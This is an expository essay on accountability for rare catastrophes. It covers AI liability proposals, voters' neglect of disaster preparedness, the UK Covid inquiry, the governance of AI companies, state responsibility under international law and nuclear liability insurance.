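American courts would probably also cut the largest awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the victims of a near miss had lost $20 million, an award of $9.5 billion would be 475 times their compensation. Weil's rule would therefore lose most of its force unless the courts accepted the harm that might have happened as the proper basis for comparison.

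Some of these difficulties would also arise if a government taxed companies on the risks they create, because it would need the same estimates. The government could at least employ specialists and correct its figures every year, whereas a jury decides only one case. But a trial starts from a real accident, and the court can force the company to hand over its documents.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making AI developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for harm from events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses", and requiring them to insure against it. This would leave less for a jury to decide, since jurors would have to judge whether an accident could easily have become a catastrophe but would not have to put a price on that possibility. The drawback is that a company would pay only for the harm a near miss actually did, so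 its insurer would have to supply the pressure to prevent something worse. Weil rejects such limits for AI because he thinks they make sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

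## Why neglecting a rare disaster seldom costs anyone their job

The threat of losing office is a weak deterrent to neglecting rare disasters, because whoever neglected the danger has usually left before the disaster happens. Unlike financial liability, the threat doesn't depend on an official's wealth. A minister could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, but a prime minister can dismiss her and voters can remove them both.

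Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens during a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, so a leader who ignores it has a 96% chance of finishing the term without anyone noticing. A minister who spends two years in a post has a 98% chance.

Now suppose a programme would halve the yearly chance of a disaster, reducing the chance of one during the term from 3.9% to 2.0%. Even if voters were certain to throw the leader out after a disaster, the programme would raise her chance of re-election by at most two percentage points. If the tax that pays for it would lower that chance by three points, she is more likely to be re-elected if she neglects the danger. This is a case of underdeterrence in which the penalty is electoral rather than financial.

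Voters also learn very little from the outcome. Suppose a voter cannot observe the programme and thinks the leader is equally likely to have adopted it or not. Four years without a disaster should raise his estimate that she adopted it from 50% to only 50.5%, because such a period is almost as likely without the programme. If the disaster happens, there is still about a one-in-three chance that she had adopted the programme. Voters who punish whoever is in office when it happens will sometimes remove a leader who did the right thing.

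### What American voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for these incentives in U.S. presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For almost every county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They also controlled for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election year.

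Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the margin of error allows for an effect at most about 15% as large as that of relief, so noisy data don't fully explain the result. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to shared benefits such as clearing debris.

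Federal spending was just as lopsided. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. The first figure could be anywhere from roughly $1.60 to $13, based on their standard error, and the second depends on assumed rates of interest and depreciation. Even $1.60 would justify the spending, but these are averages for past projects, and the next project might do less good.

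### Do voters dislike preparation or fail to notice it?

Election results show what voters reward, but not what they want. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly, using online surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

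Respondents then judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had increased spending on prevention or relief by raising taxes and cutting other programmes, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

People may not vote the way they answer surveys, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendums. They found 11 on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections since 1990. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, and legislators may have timed some of them to follow a flood.

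Differences in what voters knew may reconcile the two sets of findings. Survey respondents were told what each governor had spent, and referendum voters can read about the project on the ballot paper, but few voters know whether the president helped to pay for a levee. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this lack of publicity could explain why voters do not reward the spending. Politicians may also misread the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* describes a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and Gilens and colleagues cite evidence that state legislators believe their constituents care more about relief.

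Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short thinks officials should feel "emboldened" to invest more in prevention. On this evidence, the advice is sound only for officials who also tell voters what they have done. An official who doesn't tell them still gains nothing at the next election, whether voters are indifferent to prevention or just unaware of it.

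Voters may also doubt that preparation works. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in southern Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood. Candidates gained more support for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts. But when respondents learned that a candidate's preparations had reduced the damage, they valued those preparations about as much as effective relief. People who saw preparations succeed in earlier rounds of the experiment also seemed to reward them more in later rounds.

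Southern Malawi floods almost every year, so voters there can learn which defences work, but voters can't learn this way about a disaster that comes once a century. Hartmann also describes a model by Gailmard and Patty (2019) in which voters cannot tell whether prevention is necessary. They may then take spending on it as a sign that a politician is profiting from the contracts, so an honest leader who prepares could lose votes.

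### How officials avoid blame

Voters tend to punish losses more than they reward gains. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that this makes politicians more anxious to avoid blame than to claim credit. Fear of blame ought to make leaders more careful, but preparing for disasters is an expensive way to avoid it. A flood barrier protects a minister only from blame for floods, while an arrangement that makes somebody else responsible can protect her whatever goes wrong.

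Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, sorted officials' methods of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can manage how a failure looks, choose who is formally responsible, or follow procedures that will be easy to defend later. For rare disasters, the choice of who is responsible probably matters most, because officials make it years before anyone is paying attention.

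A government can delegate responsibility for the danger to an agency or to local councils, which then attract the blame, much as the second player did in the Zurich delegation experiment. It can also keep the mandate vague, since an agency can't visibly fail to "promote resilience" the way it can visibly fail to stockpile 50 million masks. Officials also change posts, so those in charge when the disaster comes can say that their predecessors made the decisions, and the predecessors can say that they would have acted on later warnings.

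None of this has to be deliberate. Prime ministers reshuffle their cabinets for other reasons, and delegating to experts is often sensible, so it is hard to show that anyone meant to escape blame.

### Britain's plans for a pandemic

In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the United Kingdom was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. By June 2023, official figures had recorded more than 225,000 UK deaths involving Covid-19. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had announced a public inquiry in May 2021, later chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired appeal judge. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

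The Department of Health and Social Care was formally responsible for pandemics, since Britain assigns each kind of emergency to a lead government department. But so many committees, groups and sub-groups had formed around it that Hallett described the responsibilities as "duplicative, diffuse and delegated too far from ministers and senior officials" for effective oversight. Several bodies duplicated each other's work, while gaps elsewhere went unnoticed. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

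Northern Ireland was an extreme case. Its power-sharing government was suspended from January 2017 to January 2020, and civil servants kept the departments running but could not take decisions that the law reserved for ministers. The chief medical officer, Michael McBride, did not think the complicated structures had made emergency planners ineffective, because the people working in the system knew how its parts fitted together. That may be a fair defence of the system's efficiency, but it is a poor defence of its accountability, because outsiders also need to know who is responsible. Hallett preferred a simpler system partly for that reason.

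Her main verdict was that the "processes, planning and policy" of the UK and devolved governments had failed their citizens. Like the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, she attributed most of the failure to systems. She also criticised ministers for not challenging the advice they received, and advisers for "groupthink", the habit of settling on a shared view without testing it. But the Inquiries Act 2005 does not allow an inquiry to rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability. Groupthink is an easy fault to admit, because no one person is guilty of it. Civil Service World reported that David Cameron, a former prime minister, and George Osborne, his chancellor, had themselves referred to groupthink in government as part of the problem.

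Later reports were also critical. In November 2025 Hallett described the response of all four UK governments as often "too little, too late", according to NEN's *COVID verdict*. A year later she reported on testing and contact tracing. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but the UK had no system of widespread testing for several months, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*.

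### Who lost their posts, and for what?

Several people did lose their posts during the pandemic, mostly for breaking rules. Scotland's chief medical officer, Catherine Calderwood, resigned in April 2020 after visiting her second home during lockdown. Matt Hancock, the UK health secretary, resigned in June 2021 after a newspaper published pictures of him embracing an aide in breach of social distancing guidance. Police fined the prime minister, Boris Johnson, over a gathering in Downing Street. He announced his resignation in July 2022, after dozens of members of his government quit over his handling of misconduct allegations against a colleague.

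No minister appears to have lost their job for failing to prepare. Jeremy Hunt, who ran the health department from 2012 to 2018, became chancellor in 2022. The clearest consequence for an institution came in August 2020, when Hancock announced that he would replace Public Health England.

Someone photographed breaking a clear rule is easy to identify, and the prime minister can act the same week. A decade of poor planning is harder to punish because it involves dozens of people, most of whom have moved on, and nobody can say exactly which deaths a better plan would have prevented.

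Elections did not provide the missing accountability. Voters removed the Conservatives in July 2024, but they were judging 14 years of government on many issues at once. They also voted two weeks before Hallett published her first report, so they could not consider its findings.

Hallett gave the governments six months to respond, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* records that she had received their answers by 17 January 2025. The UK government held a national pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. In November it launched a public dashboard on the inquiry's recommendations, which it last updated on 27 November 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). The dashboard should make broken promises easier to notice, but the government runs it, and nobody can compel the government to carry out the recommendations.

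### Does a risk need an owner?

In Britain, the health department owned the risk and the plan still failed. This counts against naming a risk owner, a popular remedy for diffuse responsibility. Hallett recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole country. A health department can plan for hospital beds, but it cannot order the education department to plan for closed schools or the Treasury to plan for furlough pay.

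She would instead give the job to a cabinet committee under the prime minister or deputy prime minister, with a single group of officials to carry out its policy and an independent statutory body to advise it. Whoever is responsible for a plan needs authority over everyone whose help it requires, and in a pandemic only the head of government has that. The drawback is that prime ministers are already responsible for all the government's other problems. Lead departments remain in charge of most risks, and the Cabinet Office takes a larger role when an emergency involves several departments.

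A bank's chief risk officer checks the loans that other people make. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee proposed a British government equivalent, who would lead a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience. The government chose a weaker version, with a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office and an annual statement to Parliament. An official who answers to ministers can warn them privately but can't easily embarrass them, and the annual statement requires a minister only to describe the preparations.

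The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US government to assess global catastrophic risks. It also calls for a strategy to protect civilians and an exercise to test it. Here too, no official faces a penalty for a late report or a poor strategy. The first assessment, which covered six hazards ranging from asteroids to artificial intelligence, was due in December 2023, but the research organisation RAND did not publish it until October 2024.

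Independent inquiries can compel evidence, but nothing else. Hallett's team disclosed more than 18,000 documents to the participants in its first investigation. The Cabinet Office went to court in 2023 to avoid handing over Johnson's unedited WhatsApp messages, and lost. But Hallett's first report came more than four years after the first lockdown, after Johnson and two of his successors had left office.

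Commissioners for future generations try to represent people who cannot yet vote. Wales has had one since 2016. The commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations. Those bodies must publish a response, but can decline to follow a recommendation if they have a good reason. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister also cited its cost, so her influence is hard to measure. Hallett's verdict on civil emergency planning covered Wales too, so having a commissioner had not solved the problem there.

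Offices that represent future generations are easy to remove. Israel created a parliamentary commission for future generations in 2001 and did not replace the commissioner when his term ended in 2006. Hungary reduced its separate commissioner to a deputy ombudsman in 2012. The politicians a commissioner inconveniences can usually abolish the post, and the future generations it protects cannot object.

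Two of Hallett's less noticed proposals deal more directly with the mismatch between short terms in office and rare disasters. She wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a published report on its findings within three months and an action plan within six. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance probably won't happen under any particular government, but an exercise every three years will test nearly every government that serves a full term. Voters and opposition parties could then blame a minister for a failed test without waiting for deaths. Publication is essential because Britain failed to learn enough from earlier exercises. Exercise Cygnus, in 2016, exposed serious weaknesses in planning for an influenza pandemic, but the government did not publish its report until 2020.

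### When a board tries to dismiss the chief executive

Company bosses are also unlikely to face a rare disaster while in office. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a chief executive who serves five years has a 4.9% chance of being there for it. Boards do act after a visible failure, but to prevent a catastrophe they would have to act while the company still looked successful. Boeing dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft had killed 346 people, and he left with about $62 million.

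OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how difficult that can be. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote, so its legal power to dismiss him was hardly in doubt. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

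Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. Much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, so their ability to walk out gives them something close to a veto.

The case is weak evidence on whether a board can dismiss someone for taking catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI, a later review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concern about product safety. The directors also said very little in public about their reasons. Staff might have been more divided if the board had shown them evidence of a specific danger.

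At some companies the founder doesn't need the staff's help because he controls the votes, usually through two classes of shares. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company in shares that carry ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one. He has 130 of every 217 votes, or about 60%, and can replace any director who opposes him. Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar.

By early 2026 control of the leading American AI developers stood as follows.

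| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board, whose directors the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove | Altman sits on both boards, and staff and investors could revolt again |
| Anthropic | The board, a majority of which a trust can choose; the trustees have no financial stake | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers |
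| Alphabet, owner of Google | The board | Two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes |
| Meta | The board, in law | Zuckerberg is chief executive and holds about 60% of the votes |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | The board, in law | Elon Musk is chief executive and holds a majority of the votes |

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder, so he could lose his job if Page and Brin agreed. Anthropic's trust is the most deliberate attempt to give the power to people who would not profit from taking risks, but no public dispute over a dismissal has tested it. Its trustees could face the same threat of mass departures that defeated OpenAI's board. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive would have to consent to his own removal unless there were a prosecution or a court order.

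## When the responsible party is a state

Governments create some of the gravest catastrophic risks. They own the world's nuclear weapons, and several have run secret biological weapons programmes. Voters can remove their own government, but foreigners it harms cannot. International law gives the victims' own state a claim against the state at fault. The rules are demanding, but victims can seldom find a court able to apply them.

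### Conduct, breach and reparation

The standard statement of the rules is a set of 59 articles that the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, adopted in 2001. Courts treat many of the articles as binding custom, although they are not a treaty. The text, which appears in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), sets two conditions for responsibility and describes its consequences. Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory and starts an epidemic in a neighbouring country.

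1. **Attribution.** The conduct must count as the state's own. If a ministry or a city government runs the laboratory, it does, even if the staff disobeyed orders. A private laboratory's conduct normally counts only if the state directed or controlled it.
2. **Breach.** The conduct must violate an international duty that bound the state at the time. It is no defence that the laboratory complied with national law.
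3. **Reparation.** The state must restore the earlier situation as far as possible and pay for the remaining financial damage. If that is not enough, it must also give satisfaction, such as an apology.

A state can't always avoid responsibility by blaming private actors, because it may have had a duty to stop them. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Iran responsible for failing to protect the staff.

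The second condition is hard to apply to rare disasters because, under the articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. A government could therefore run a dangerous laboratory for 20 years and, if no accident occurred, never breach that duty, though it could breach a separate rule requiring it to inspect the building or report on it.

The articles do not limit the amount of reparation. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2007) discusses the worry that full reparation might be "crippling" and answers that compensation already excludes indirect or remote damage. An earlier draft would have protected a population's means of subsistence, but the Commission dropped that clause. Unlike companies, states can raise taxes to pay compensation. But a $10 trillion disaster would cost about a third of what the American economy produces in a year,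 so even the richest state might be close to judgment-proof.

### Sharing responsibility between states

When several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the victim can pursue any of them but cannot recover more than the loss suffered. A state that pays may be able to claim a contribution from the others. This resembles joint and several liability, which the International Law Commission deliberately neither adopted as a general rule nor excluded. The Commission starts from the principle that each state is responsible for its own conduct.

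In older cases, courts were generous to victims. In 1946, mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, killed more than 40 British sailors. Yugoslavia had apparently laid them, but the ICJ held Albania responsible because it should have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The court awarded Britain its full claim, with no deduction for Yugoslavia's part.

A tribunal went further in the *Zafiro* case, about looting in the Philippines in 1898. The crew of an American supply ship had looted alongside people whom nobody could identify. Since the tribunal could not separate the crew's share of the damage, it held the United States liable for all of it. It refused to add interest because it accepted that others had caused a considerable part of the damage.

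These cases involved few contributors. If 100 states pollute the same river, each commits a separate act, and the articles don't say how to divide responsibility for the damage. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, a set of proposals by legal scholars, would have states share responsibility when their separate wrongful acts contribute to one indivisible injury. This helps the victim bring a claim, but a state that caused 1% of the pollution would resist paying for all the damage.

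The Nauru case shows how the parties can settle such a dispute themselves. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly administered the island while phosphate mining stripped much of its land. Nauru sued only Australia. In 1992 the ICJ let the case proceed without the other two, but did not decide whether Australia would owe the whole sum. Australia then settled for A$107 million, and Britain and New Zealand later agreed to contribute.

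### Immunity, consent and the veto

International law generally gives foreign states immunity from lawsuits in a victim's own country, even for terrible acts. In 2012, the ICJ held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by ordering it to compensate victims of Nazi crimes. Many countries make an exception for commercial dealings, so a state is easier to sue for failing to pay for a shipment of wheat than for starting an epidemic.

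State immunity does not apply at the International Court of Justice, but the court can hear a case only if both states have consented. They can consent in a treaty, for a single dispute, or through a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has a general declaration in force, and it contains exceptions.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Six had not accepted the court's jurisdiction, so only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead. The court dismissed those three in 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case the judges split 8–8, and the court's president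 cast the deciding vote.

Even a state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) may get nothing. If the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it, but any permanent member can veto the measure. In 1986 the ICJ ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply and never paid compensation.

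An injured state can also take countermeasures by suspending some of its own obligations towards the state at fault, such as trade concessions. Countermeasures must be proportionate and cannot involve force. They suit large economies, because a small island that suspended its trade concessions to China would mostly hurt itself.

The Security Council can be very effective when its permanent members agree. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council set up a commission that awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, including sums for environmental damage. A levy on Iraq's oil exports funded the awards, and the last payment was made in 2022. But Iraq was easier to hold responsible than many other states would be, because it had lost a war, had oil to sell and had no veto.

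### A reactor and a satellite

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Soviet officials said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Other countries destroyed milk and vegetables, and Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on nearly 10,000 farms, lifting the last controls in 2012. The Soviet Union paid no compensation abroad. Several governments compensated their own farmers instead, and none brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union.

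The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl reactor, so the responsible party was easy to identify. But it had not joined either of the main treaties on nuclear liability, so other countries seeking compensation would have had to rely on a general duty not to cause serious harm across borders. Lawyers disagreed about whether that duty required proof of carelessness, and the Soviet Union had not accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could decide the matter. Governments with reactors of their own may also have been reluctant to set a precedent that could be used against them.

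The Soviet Union behaved differently over Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a nuclear reactor that broke up over northern Canada in January 1978. The Soviet Union had joined the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which makes the launching state strictly liable for damage on the ground. Canada claimed about C$6 million, well under half of what the search and clean-up had cost. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, which the International Law Commission describes as an ex gratia payment, one made without admitting liability.

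The treaty probably made the difference, because it specified in advance who would pay and removed the argument over fault. The small sum must have helped too, and two cases are not enough to separate these explanations. Even under the treaty, Canada had no way to compel payment. The treaty provides for a claims commission, but the commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be.

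### Missouri's judgment against China

Missouri sued China over Covid-19 in April 2020, mainly alleging that Chinese officials had allowed the virus to spread and had hidden the danger. A federal appeals court held in January 2024 that immunity blocked those claims, but it allowed a separate claim that China had bought up much of the world's protective equipment while concealing how serious the outbreak was. The court treated this conduct as commercial activity with a direct effect in the United States, which falls under an exception in the American immunity statute.

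China never appeared in court, and on 7 March 2025 a federal judge entered a default judgment of about $24.5 billion against it. He found that Missouri had lost about $8.2 billion, nearly all of it in tax revenue, and tripled that sum under antitrust law.

The judgment is weak evidence that courts can hold a state to account for a pandemic. The legal theory that succeeded concerned the market for masks, not the origin of the virus, so a country that caused a pandemic but bought no masks would have remained immune. Nobody challenged the estimate of lost revenue in court, either.

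Collecting the money is even harder, because a state's property has its own immunity. Missouri can't seize embassies, and for other assets it must usually show that the Chinese state used them for the commercial activity on which the claim is based. Missouri officials spoke of seizing Chinese-owned farmland, but a company that owns land is legally separate from the Chinese government. In late 2025 Missouri asked the State Department to deliver formal notice of the judgment to Beijing, which is required before any seizure. Meanwhile, the city of Wuhan and two Chinese research bodies sued Missouri in a Wuhan court for about $50 billion. Missouri had collected nothing by the end of 2025.

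| Case | Basis of the claim | Who could decide it | What the state paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel | Failure to warn ships | ICJ, with Albania's consent | $2 million, agreed 43 years after the award |
| Nauru | Agreement on running the territory | ICJ, with Australia's consent | A$107 million, in a settlement |
| Invasion of Kuwait | Unlawful war | Commission set up by the Security Council | $52.4 billion |
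| Cosmos 954 | Treaty with strict liability | Claims commission, which neither side used | C$3 million, about half the claim |
| Chernobyl | General duty not to harm other countries | No court that the Soviet Union accepted | Nothing abroad |
| Covid-19 (Missouri) | American antitrust law | American court, without China's participation | Nothing by the end of 2025 |

### The world court on climate change

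On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave an advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change. The UN General Assembly had asked for it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. An advisory opinion needs no state's consent, so the court was able to address the conduct of every large emitter, but the opinion is not binding.

The judges held unanimously that states have duties to protect the climate under both treaties and customary law. The court rejected large emitters' argument that the climate treaties were a complete system that displaced the general rules of state responsibility. A state that fails to take appropriate action, for example by subsidising fossil fuels or not regulating private companies, may commit a wrongful act.

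The court said that a state can be in breach, and have to stop, without proof that it caused any particular damage, but that compensation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the wrongful act and the injury. It divided causation into two questions: whether climate change caused the event, and how far the damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states. The court thought the link was weaker than for local pollution but not impossible to prove, and said it must be assessed case by case.

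The number of contributors was not a defence either. The court said scientists can determine each state's share of total emissions, past and present. It also said an injured state may pursue each responsible state separately, but it gave no formula for dividing the loss.

It also said that the wrongful act is the failure to meet a duty, not the emissions themselves. This could greatly reduce the damages. Suppose a country emitted 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over a period when a careful country in its position would have emitted 8 billion. Only the extra 2 billion tonnes, a fifth of the total, would be wrongful, and the parties would argue at length about the 8 billion estimate. Suits against oil companies raise a similar difficulty when the alleged wrong is deception.

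The opinion's practical effects have been modest so far. In early 2026 Vanuatu circulated a draft General Assembly resolution to put the opinion into practice, and the United States urged other governments to press for its withdrawal. The resolution would not bind states even if it were adopted. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the UN's main climate treaty. According to the court, customary duties apply even to states outside the treaties. However, a state that had also refused the court's jurisdiction could ignore those duties at little legal risk.

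Domestic courts may turn out to matter more, because a state can't claim foreign immunity in its own courts. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, its Caribbean territory, from climate change. The court relied on European human rights law and ordered the government to do better. People in Vanuatu have no equivalent claim against the countries that emit the most.

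### Treaties without enforcement

A state is responsible only if it breaches a duty, so it matters which dangers the treaties cover. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, surveyed the rules that existed in 2019 for eight kinds of hazard. They found that treaties on climate change and nuclear weapons generally lacked strong means of enforcement, and that no central body had the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks. For some dangers, states had hardly any duty to breach. For example, no binding treaty specifically governed solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. A country whose rains failed after another country's experiment would have to rely on the same general duty that proved so uncertain after Chernobyl.

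Biological weapons are the opposite case, because the ban is clear but there is almost no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's role in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

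Rhodes and Kemp contrast the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, which had three staff, with the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons, which had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. Inspectors would make a violator much easier to identify, but they can't punish it. In 2017 an international investigation blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack, and Russia used its veto to end the investigators' mandate. Members of the chemical weapons treaty did impose a mild sanction in 2021, when they suspended Syria's voting rights.

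The International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks promptly and to maintain basic systems for detecting them. States had until 2012 to build those systems, and most missed the deadline. A state that thinks another has broken the regulations can negotiate or ask the head of the WHO to help, but it can go to arbitration only if the other state agrees. Amendments in force since September 2025 created a committee to support compliance, but the committee cannot punish anyone. The United States rejected the amendments.

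The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's members adopted in May 2025, adds duties concerning prevention, health workers and access to vaccines. It was not in force in late 2026. States cannot sign it until they have adopted an annex on sharing virus samples and the resulting vaccines. They had aimed to finish the annex by May 2026. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. It gives the WHO no authority to change national laws or order lockdowns. The United States, which left the WHO in January 2026, will not be a party.

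Even weak treaties can influence states. When a treaty includes a duty to report outbreaks, other governments can cite that duty when they complain, and states may comply to protect their reputation or because they expect others to comply. But a government may stay silent if it would certainly lose trade by announcing an outbreak and would face almost no penalty for not reporting it. A stricter treaty might not solve this, because the states most likely to break it could decline to join.

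### Would a global body be more accountable?

One response is to give international institutions more power. Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, argues that this would make accountability worse. Citizens of a country know who can vote, how the votes are counted and whom they can remove. Under global governance, it is unclear who the majority is, so officials can claim to act for humanity though no one can dismiss them. He adds that an institution powerful enough to enforce rules worldwide could itself threaten humanity.

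Events in Haiti support him. UN peacekeepers brought cholera there in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. Genetic evidence tied the strain to Nepal, where the peacekeepers came from. American courts upheld the UN's immunity when victims sued, and Haitians could not vote anyone at the UN out of office. The UN apologised in 2016 for not doing enough but accepted no legal liability, and it raised only a small part of the $400 million it had promised to seek.

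Lerner's examples of accountable states are less convincing. He cites the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a success for politically accountable bodies. But the project was so secret that most of Congress did not know what it was paying for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Voters could not judge it until the bombs had fallen. NASA's search for asteroids is a better example, since Congress ordered it publicly and reviews its budget every year.

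He also thinks separate national efforts are more likely to find a solution. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. This is a good argument for decentralised research on vaccines. It is also an argument against leaving dangerous work to each country's discretion, because if ten independent laboratories each have a 10% chance of releasing a virus, there is a 65% chance that at least one does.

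The larger gap in the argument is that a government answers to its own citizens, while a global catastrophe mostly harms other people. Even if Soviet citizens could have voted their leaders out in 1986, Welsh sheep farmers would have had no say. American evidence that voters reward relief far more than preparation suggests that elections are a weak safeguard at home too. An international body with the power only to inspect laboratories and publish its findings could avoid some of Lerner's objections, because it would not need to govern anyone. Its reports would give voters, foreign governments and courts the kind of evidence that Sverdlovsk's victims waited 13 years for.

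## Naming one payer in advance and backing it with insurance

Governments can decide who will pay for a disaster long before it happens, as they did in the treaty on space objects, which covered the Soviet satellite that fell on Canada. The nuclear industry has the most developed rules of this kind. Legislators wrote them in the 1950s and 1960s, when companies were reluctant to build reactors or supply parts because a single accident could bankrupt them.

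### How channelling works

Under ordinary law, the victims of a reactor accident might have to prove which of the operator, a parts maker, the designer or the maintenance firm had been careless. Channelling removes this burden by placing all liability on the operator, which in most countries must pay even if it did nothing wrong.

That rule would do little for victims if the operator couldn't pay, so the operator must also buy insurance. Insurers won't sell unlimited cover, so most countries cap what the operator can owe. Because a cap leaves victims of the worst accidents without full compensation, governments or other reactor owners contribute money beyond what the policy pays. Channelling liability to the operator also makes more insurance available. Parts makers and designers don't need their own nuclear policies, so insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk on a site behind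 one policy.

### A $50 billion accident in the United States

The American rules come from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which originally limited liability to $560 million per accident. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, private insurers covered $60 million and the federal government promised the other $500 million. Congress later replaced the government's promise with a charge on the industry. If an accident costs more than the site's insurance covers, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a limit per reactor. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor was licensed, this arrangement had made the federal money unnecessary for large reactors.

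In August 2026, the regulations required $500 million of insurance for each site and, after an accident, a payment of up to $158.026 million for each reactor (eCFR, *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, 2026). If an accident at one reactor did $50 billion of damage to the public, it would use up the money from the 95-reactor pool as follows:

| Source of money | Amount | Damage still unpaid |
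|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy for the site | $0.5 billion | $49.5 billion |
| $158 million for each of 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $34.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge on those payments | $0.75 billion | $33.7 billion |
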